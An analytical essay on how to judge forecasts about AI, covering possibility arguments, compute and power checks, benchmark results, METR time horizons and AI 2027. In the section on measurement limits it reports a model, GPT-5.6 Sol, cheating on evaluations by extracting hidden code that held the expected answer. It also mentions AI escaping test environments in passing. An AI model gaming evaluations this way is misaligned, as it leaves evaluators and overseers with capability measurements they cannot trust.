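One mistake is to treat something as impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea levels entirely on climate models. The models left out the melting of polar ice sheets, which scientists already knew mattered, so the range was too narrow. Someone who dismisses an AI danger because no current system has displayed it makes the same mistake.

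Ruling out every known route to an outcome also doesn't prove that the outcome is impossible. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, physicists argued that no consistent theory allowed it to create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz presumes that the collider is safe, but he points out that a theory nobody had thought of might have allowed such black holes. His point is logically fair, though it applies to almost any reassurance. A company that has blocked every known way for an AI system to escape its test environment hasn't shown that escape is impossible, but it has made escape less likely.

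Advocates of a technology are more prone to confuse what could happen with what somebody could bring about. For example, the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy could be even, but nobody can make it even. In 2011 the environmental organisation WWF presented a scenario in which the world ran entirely on renewable energy by 2050, and concluded that the goal was achievable. Betz objects that the scenario relied on favourable circumstances that no government could guarantee. Likewise, a scenario in which AI ends poverty doesn't show that any company or government knows how to bring that about.

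The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) suggests checking an extreme scenario by examining each link in the story separately, then asking whether the outcome, or the speed at which it arrives, breaks a physical or other constraint. She calls a scenario "borderline impossible" if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. That label would not work well for AI. Experts disagree about nearly every long-range claim, so many futures would sound close to impossible merely because they are disputed.

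### When the opposite argument is just as good

A claim that passes these checks may still be a poor basis for a decision. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied what he calls mere possibility arguments, which draw a conclusion about what to do solely from the fact that an action could have some consequence. In the negative form, A can lead to B and B would be bad, so people should not do A. In the positive form, B would be good, so people should do A.

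Such arguments are sometimes sound. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, points it at his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. But people can invent arguments of this form without limit. For example, almost any action, or a failure to act, could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war.

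In one of Hansson's two tests, the test of alternative effects, you look for an opposite consequence of A that is at least as plausible and important as B. The pistol warning passes because nothing comparably good could come of pulling the trigger. Hansson also applies the test to the fear that nanotechnology will produce insect-sized robots for military attacks. The robots could also gather intelligence that might prevent wars. He leaves the dispute open, since critics can respond that terrorists would use the robots too, and defenders can reply that the robots would help find terrorists.

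In the test of alternative causes, you ask whether B, or something equally important, is just as plausible without A. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology could make desalination cheap, but nobody knew which technology would do so, and biotechnology might have. Cheap desalination was therefore a reason to fund science in general, not nanotechnology in particular. Critics said nanotechnology would create a gap between those who had it and those who didn't, but almost any useful technology would do that.

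These tests work on AI arguments from every side. Some people might argue that companies should stop developing AI because it could help someone design a pandemic virus, but it could also help someone design the vaccine that stops a pandemic. Others might say governments must fund AI because it could give us clean energy, but other research could do the same. Opponents of regulation might say parliaments should leave AI alone because regulation could delay a cure for cancer, but regulation could also prevent an accident that would set medical AI back by decades. Hansson noticed that enthusiasts and critics of nanotechnology each knew well how uncertain the other side's predictions were, and tended to play down the uncertainty of their own.

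An equally good opposite argument cancels the original one, but it doesn't show that people should do the opposite, as Hansson concedes in a note. It also cancels the original only while both arguments rely on bare possibilities. If biologists showed that AI made viruses much easier to design but did little to speed up the manufacture and delivery of vaccines, the virus argument would no longer be a mere possibility argument, and anyone making the vaccine reply would have to address that evidence. For this reason, Betz calls arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, and suggests treating them as rough first steps towards better ones.

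Hansson later included the two tests in a longer procedure, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011). He recommends starting with a deliberate search for possibilities that point in different directions. Scientists then refute some of them or make them more specific, and the two tests come next. The arguments that remain deserve more weight if the danger is new, has no limit in space or time, or interferes with a complex system. By these criteria, an argument about an AI system that copied itself across the internet would deserve more weight than one about a faulty chatbot in one shop. Finally, decision-makers look for a course of action they could still defend afterwards, however things turned out.

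### The technological horizon

Hansson's tests help people compare arguments, but people also have to choose which futures to examine. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar limits that choice to futures within a "technological horizon", where the AI is a plausible extension of existing systems and the laws, markets and habits around it stay roughly as they are.

Both restrictions reduce the guesswork, because almost any story will fit if the technology and the society can change without limit. They also have a practical advantage, since researchers can alter a system that resembles today's but can do little about a purely imaginary one except call for all AI research to stop.

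Within the horizon, Lazar looks for hazards and opportunities, meaning features that make bad or good outcomes more likely. He doesn't try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents greatly extend what their owners can do, and a few large technology companies already control the platforms on which much of the economy runs. Lazar infers that agents will tend to concentrate power further, but not that they must, since laws or rival products could prevent it.

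A hazard claim is easier to defend than a full prediction, which is partly why it is harder to refute. If power does not become more concentrated, Lazar could say that the tendency was real but something else outweighed it. He could reduce this problem by naming a measure, such as the share of agents' purchases that goes through the five largest platforms, and saying what level would count against his claim.

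Lazar thinks looking ahead is most worthwhile when progress is rapid, inventions reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. But he cites two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that technologies usually take a long time to get from the laboratory into wide use. Lazar replies that AI companies can send a new model to enormous numbers of people in a software update, though he accepts that some uses will spread slowly. For example, an update can put a model on a hospital's computers overnight, but the hospital still has to decide what staff may use it for.

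Lazar then asks whether transformative AI lies beyond the horizon. By "transformative" he means AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. One example is Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Lazar admits that predicting what such AI would achieve is like predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. He also takes seriously the view that speculation so far ahead rarely gives a reason for any particular action, and that people will discard it once they have better evidence.

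He still concludes that transformative AI is probably within the horizon. He argues that there is a real chance it will arrive within a decade. If it does, he expects that its architecture will probably be much like that of present systems, the wider world will be fairly stable, and the companies now leading the field will probably build it.

The point about companies is the strongest, because present governments can regulate companies that already exist. The point about architecture is weaker. Lazar says that future systems will resemble today's at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 model that works through problems step by step, resembles GPT-2 from 2019. But someone who knew GPT-2 well in 2019 would have had trouble predicting what R1 could do, so a similar design doesn't make a system's abilities predictable. The assumption of a stable society may hold on the day transformative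 AI arrives, but by definition the technology then changes nearly everything. Lazar recognises this and says people who theorise about such a world should explain how it would develop from the present one, rather than just imagine it ten years later.

People can already investigate some questions about transformative AI, such as who would own it, which laws would apply to it at first, and whether its makers have any plan for democratic control. Lazar suggests asking the companies about democratic control. Researchers can also list the present assumptions that transformative AI would break. For example, much of our political thinking assumes that people have roughly equal abilities and cannot copy or merge themselves, but software agents could copy and merge themselves. But what science or daily life would look like twenty years after it arrives is too far off to predict, and a detailed description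 would be closer to fiction than to forecasting.

### A training run a thousand times larger

Claims about the size of future training runs are easier to test, because a run needs resources people can count. Suppose someone claims that by the end of 2030 a developer will complete a training run that uses 1,000 times as much computation as Grok 4's, or about 5 × 10²⁹ operations.

The check assumes that the run lasts 180 days and that the chips do useful work at 40% of their top speed. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and the check assumes that chips in 2030 will do five times as much work per watt. It also assumes that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $40 billion, 60% of it for chips.

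- **Growth in computation.** In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI found that the computation in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes between 4.3 and 5 years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the trend reaches the target between late 2029 and mid-2030, just in time.
- **Electricity.** The run would need the equivalent of 80 million H100s, which would draw about 113 gigawatts. The more efficient chips bring this down to about 22.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres puts the largest one in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts, so the run would need about 24 of them. It would use 97 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours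 in 2024 and projected about 945 for 2030.
- **Chips.** On these assumptions the chips would cost $540 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). One training run would therefore take everything Nvidia now sells to data centres for about a year and a half.
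- **Money.** The total would be about $900 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion on all their capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware.
- **Construction time.** A 180-day run must begin by early July 2030, less than four years from October 2026. The IEA says that a data centre takes two to three years to build, but that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The developer would probably have to generate much of its own power or spread the run over many sites.

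None of this refutes the claim, because the world could produce the electricity and the money exists. But the other checks show that the run would be an extraordinary project, even though the trend in computation made it look routine. In August 2025 Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, less than this run would need. A run 100 times the size of Grok 4's is much easier to believe, since it would need about 2.3 gigawatts and $90 billion.

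The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chips of 2030 do ten times as much work per watt and the run lasts a year, the power needed falls to about 5.6 gigawatts, though the developer then has to start by the end of 2029. If chips don't improve at all, the 180-day run needs 113 gigawatts. Anyone can reach the answer they want by choosing one set of assumptions and ignoring the others. Betz describes a German minister who did something like this in 2015. Auditors estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion, and the minister said the €38.3 billion that the energy companies had set aside was enough.

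The limits in the check also differ in how firm they are. Physical limits are fixed for a given method. A run needs energy, and signals between distant sites cannot travel faster than light, but a more efficient chip needs less energy for the same calculation. Economic limits depend on prices and on what investors expect. "Nobody will spend that much" is a forecast about investors, and the four companies' planned spending rose by 77% in a single year. Institutional limits, such as permits, queues for grid connections and export controls on chips, can tighten or loosen, because a government can speed up a power line or forbid one. Nordmann complains that enthusiasts confuse what physics allows with what people can build. Sceptics can make a similar mistake by confusing what people will currently pay for or permit with what physics allows.

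Passing the resource check would not show what the trained model could do. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computation among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because those trends follow from the economics of hardware. But a claim that more computation will produce a particular ability needs separate evidence.

### Facts bind sceptics too

Claims that AI cannot do something also have to fit the facts, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly the facts can change. This test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard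 harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers.

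The errors could have made the early score too low, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems (21 problems) were faulty and the early model had actually solved all of them, its score would have been only about 47%.

In March 2026 it was accurate to say that AI models almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3. It would have been a mistake to infer that models of this kind could never do well on it, because the low scores applied only to the models that had been tested. Betz warns against this kind of inference, which treats what is unverified as impossible.

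Later developments have also counted against more careful arguments for a limit. Lazar recalls that many people thought only a machine with general human-level intelligence could master language. He also describes a more technical argument that he thinks was plausible at the time. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and they used to use the same amount of computation on each token, regardless of its importance. They also built on what they had already written, so they rarely went back to correct a bad step. Developers then trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which lets them use more computation on harder problems and return to earlier steps. The weakness was real, but the argument depended on nobody finding a way around it.

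Sceptics still have good grounds to question these results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. A score therefore measures the model and the surrounding software together, and anyone comparing scores over time should use the same harness. The foundation also says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

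A model's training data may also include test questions or close variants of them. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this across widely used tests. They also say that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best models score near the top. Language models drafted most of their report's text, and the researchers directed and checked the work.

Even a legitimate top score measures only performance on the kind of task in the test. The FrontierMath problems have definite answers that somebody has already worked out, while a research mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Lazar uses "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between an AI agent performing a complicated task impressively in a demonstration and performing it dependably at work. Neither test measures that gap, how many employers would use such a system, or what damage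 it could do.

These two tests also don't show that AI will soon overcome every other obstacle. They are famous partly because scores on them rose so fast, and tests on which models have barely improved get less attention. One success refutes the claim that AI can never do a particular task, but the claim that AI will soon be able to do every task needs much more evidence.

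## Projecting capabilities from measured trends

A forecaster who has several years of measurements can extend the trend to estimate a future value. To do this responsibly, the forecaster should choose a measure, fit a trend, and test it against results not used in the fit. They should then repeat the calculation under other reasonable assumptions and say where the measure stops working. Any of these steps can change the answer by months or years.

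The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

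### How METR estimates a time horizon

The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The AI model attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.

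Models generally do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the chance of success for any task length. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two figures fit a curve with k = 1. On that curve, the model would succeed on 89% of two-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks,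 and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The ten-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but it supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability.

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when the OpenAI model had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

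### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose someone wants to know when AI models will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, then

days needed = doubling time × log₂(167/12)

The logarithm is 3.8, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. The doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. METR (2026) calculated three doubling times in January.

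| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Days to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 747 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 497 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 337 | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by more than a year, and each choice is defensible. With a long window, a few unusually strong models affect the estimate less, but the projection is reliable only if whatever drove progress in 2019 still does. A short window captures a recent change of pace, but it contains few models and may project a temporary burst into the future. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling time of about seven months and noted that progress might have sped up since 2024.

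All three versions assume exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowdown. Growth could still slow later, for example because longer horizons may need more computation and the supply of electricity and chips is limited.

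### Testing the trend on a model it has not seen

METR published these doubling times a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, so we can test them against that model. On the new set of tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. Projecting half a year ahead from there gives 6.8 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 9.4 hours with 131 days, and 14.8 hours with 89 days. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, which is between the two faster projections.

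The test can't rule out the slow rate either. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which contains all three predictions. When the uncertainty is that wide, a forecaster learns very little from one more model. Lee also says the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

A statistician can also hold back some of the existing data, fit the curve to the rest, and score its predictions of the held-back data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) did this for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, using scoring rules from the same family as the Brier score. Fithian's method allowed for a curved relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, and it predicted the held-back results better than METR's method.

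Fithian found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models of 2023 had horizons of about 3.5 minutes, so the growth rates fitted to data since 2023 cover this easier range. If Fithian is right, those rates may overstate how fast horizons will grow from 12 hours to 167.

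### Varying the other assumptions

The starting point is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. With a doubling every 131 days, the horizon reaches a working month in July 2026 if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, and in November 2027 if it was 5 hours.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the projected date further. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, so the same three doubling times apply. They give dates from July 2027 to February 2029.

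The measured trend also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR replaced its older set of 170 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR considers the new set an improvement but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

Errors in the measured human completion times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.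 An error of that size would shift the projected date of a one-working-month horizon by three and a half to eight months, depending on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

METR also corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut to the starting horizon delays the projected date by one to two months, less than any of the other changes above. But METR calculated the doubling times in the table before the correction.

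### Where the measure stops working

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. The working-month projection ends at a horizon more than ten times the 16-hour limit, so nobody could use these tasks to confirm that a model had reached it.

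Cheating made the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in summer 2026, hard to measure. METR (2026) reported more detected cheating for this model than for any other public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under another treatment. The lowest estimate is 3.9 doublings short of a working month, while the highest is already past it. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

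Cheating can complicate the statistics, and its significance also depends on what the measure is for. An employer who wants working software gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key. Someone worried about AI systems breaking out of their test environments might be more interested in the cheating than in the score.

The tasks also differ from most jobs. They are self-contained, they have clear success criteria, and the people METR timed knew no more about the project than a new employee would. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks rarely penalise mistakes or involve other agents, and criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since programming is office work and rising scores on programming tasks are relevant to it. But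 METR itself expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests with much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI tests designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results.

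The likely reason is that companies train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A forecaster can therefore extend the time-horizon trend to other software tasks with some confidence, but needs separate evidence to predict how well AI will choose a research direction or run a company.

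### How the trend compares with real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports on the use of AI agents by the company's own researchers. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

Naam argues that such figures discredit the famous charts. He puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation he cites from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for results on many tests, predicts horizons 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. He also says that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the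 charts predicted.

OpenAI's figures suggest that Naam is right about the 80% horizon but that the 50% horizon grew much faster. A rough check is to draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints). The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. That rate is within the range of METR's doubling times, though the level is far lower. Each curve has only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, somebody could describe the same seven months as rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on which horizon they used.

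An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks can be very useful to a researcher who checks its work. An employer who wants to leave it unsupervised cares more about the length of tasks it completes at least 80% of the time. Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff gave them harder work, the figures understate the progress.

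### AI 2027

Some forecasters build a model of what drives the trend instead of just extending it. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems learn to program better than any person, speed up the company's research, and help produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills nearly everybody.

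*AI 2027* presents a scenario and supports it with quantitative forecasts. One estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the programming work of the best engineers faster and more cheaply. Another estimates how quickly such a system would lead to superintelligence. The scenario's 2027 date is right only if both forecasts are. The title gives the year its authors said was the single most likely, but their median dates were later.

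One method for dating the superhuman coder used METR's time horizons. It gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months.

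In June 2025 a blogger writing as titotal published a long critique of this model. He argued that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted past data poorly, and that the model's results hardly depended on the starting horizon. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the model takes 28 months to reach a horizon of one working month if it starts from 15 minutes, and 36 months if it starts from 15 seconds. Cutting the starting horizon to one-sixtieth therefore adds only eight months, compared with almost 27 months on an ordinary exponential curve. If such an important input barely changes the answer, the answer comes mostly from the shape of the curve, which the modellers chose.

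Eli Lifland, one of the authors, replied that titotal had found real errors, and he corrected some of them. He defended the curve's general shape, arguing that later doublings should be easier because somebody who can complete a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require many. He also argued that an AI system that could do everything a person can would have no obvious upper limit on task length, while an exponential curve gives a finite length at every date. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't justify the 10% figure in particular or a specific date for the acceleration to begin.

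This dispute matters more for longer forecasts. If both curves start from 12-hour tasks in February 2026, with a first doubling of 131 days, the accelerating curve reaches tasks that take a working month in April 2027, two months before the exponential one. It reaches tasks as long as a 40-year career (80,000 hours) in September 2028, nearly two years before the exponential one. Measurements of the next few doublings will therefore not easily distinguish the two curves, even though they lead to very different conclusions about superintelligence.

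Early results also misled people. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noted that the superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. The commenter called this strong evidence against the curve. That verdict was premature, because Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours the following spring, a few months later than the line projected. However, part of the rise came from METR's change of tasks, and one point near the line doesn't show that the curve has the right shape.

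Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025. It initially put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group has since revised its dates. It has also compared events with the original *AI 2027* scenario, and estimates that they are moving at 65% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* placed the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 90% of the pace, that date becomes roughly June 2027, and at 65% it becomes March 2028. This conversion assumes a constant pace, but the scenario's pace keeps increasing because AI speeds up research.

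*AI 2027* deserves credit because its authors published details that others could criticize and recorded how their views changed. A pseudonymous blogger did much of the work of stress-testing its model. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely stress-test influential models of AI progress and publish how sensitive the models' results are to their assumptions.

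### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The later part of *AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. People call this loop recursive self-improvement once AI can develop its successors without human involvement. Researchers can't determine how strong the loop will become by fitting trends to past data, but they can look for signs that it has begun.

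For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for its size.

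Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The result also relies on Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

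There are other explanations. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, though they leave open how much AI contributed. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which specifically ruled out training computation, because companies also spend money on staff, data and smaller experiments. METR thinks such factors may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Readers can't judge that argument because of the redactions.

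OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to the same Russian report, its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of about 111 and 130 days. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents alone could double the pace of progress, its index should probably be rising faster than this. Anthropic's unreleased models may be more useful for research, but nobody outside the two companies can compare them.

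Claims about individual productivity are much larger and less reliable. METR's informal polls found that Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Six months earlier, in a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

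Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with overall progress only 1.9 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor m and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

With m = 12, an overall speed-up of 1.9 means that f is about 52%. The rest of the work might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. Even infinitely fast AI help with the same tasks would raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.1, so further acceleration would require AI to take over more of the remaining work. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

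OpenAI used a different question, asking 101 research staff what their teams would give up to keep AI agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents can do what the full team could do without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still opinions, but the question makes people weigh the agents against colleagues they would miss. OpenAI (2026) said in its September post that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

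The evidence favours some acceleration from AI, but it doesn't establish that AI has doubled the pace of progress across the industry or that the feedback loop now sustains itself. A forecaster who believes in the loop should also avoid counting it twice. The 89-day doubling time comes from models since 2024, so it already includes whatever help AI gave in building them. Multiplying the growth rate by 1.9 would count some of that help again.

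## Getting from a capability to a harm

A correct forecast of what AI systems will be able to do would still leave open how much damage they will cause. Anyone who moves straight from "the system can do X" to "X will cause harm Y" has assumed that a whole chain of other conditions will hold. Take a model that can write fraudulent emails:

- The system has the capability. In a test, its emails fool people.
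- Somebody has access to it, through a public chatbot, a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download.
- Someone or something uses it to do harm. This is usually a person, but it could be the AI system itself.
- The attempt succeeds outside the laboratory, against a busy accountant instead of a paid volunteer.
- Defences fail. The spam filter lets the email through, and the bank doesn't question the payment.
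- The damage is large. A company that loses $5,000 has suffered a harm, but not the kind people have in mind when they warn of economic collapse.

Promises depend on a similar chain. If a model can propose good drug molecules, somebody still has to test them on patients, win approval, manufacture them and persuade doctors to prescribe them. Denials often rely on a single link, because one failed condition is enough to stop the harm. A sceptic who relies on spam filters therefore has less to prove than the person giving the warning, but still has to show that the filters will keep working as the emails improve.

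### Multiplying uncertain steps

Suppose tests have settled what the system can do. The expected damage in a year is then

people with access × share who try × chance of success × chance that defences fail × damage per attack

A million people might have access to a hypothetical weapon, and one in 100,000 of them might try to use it in a given year. Perhaps 1% of attempts produce a working weapon, defences fail against 10% of those, and each successful attack kills 100,000 people. That works out to an average of one successful attack a century, or 1,000 expected deaths a year.

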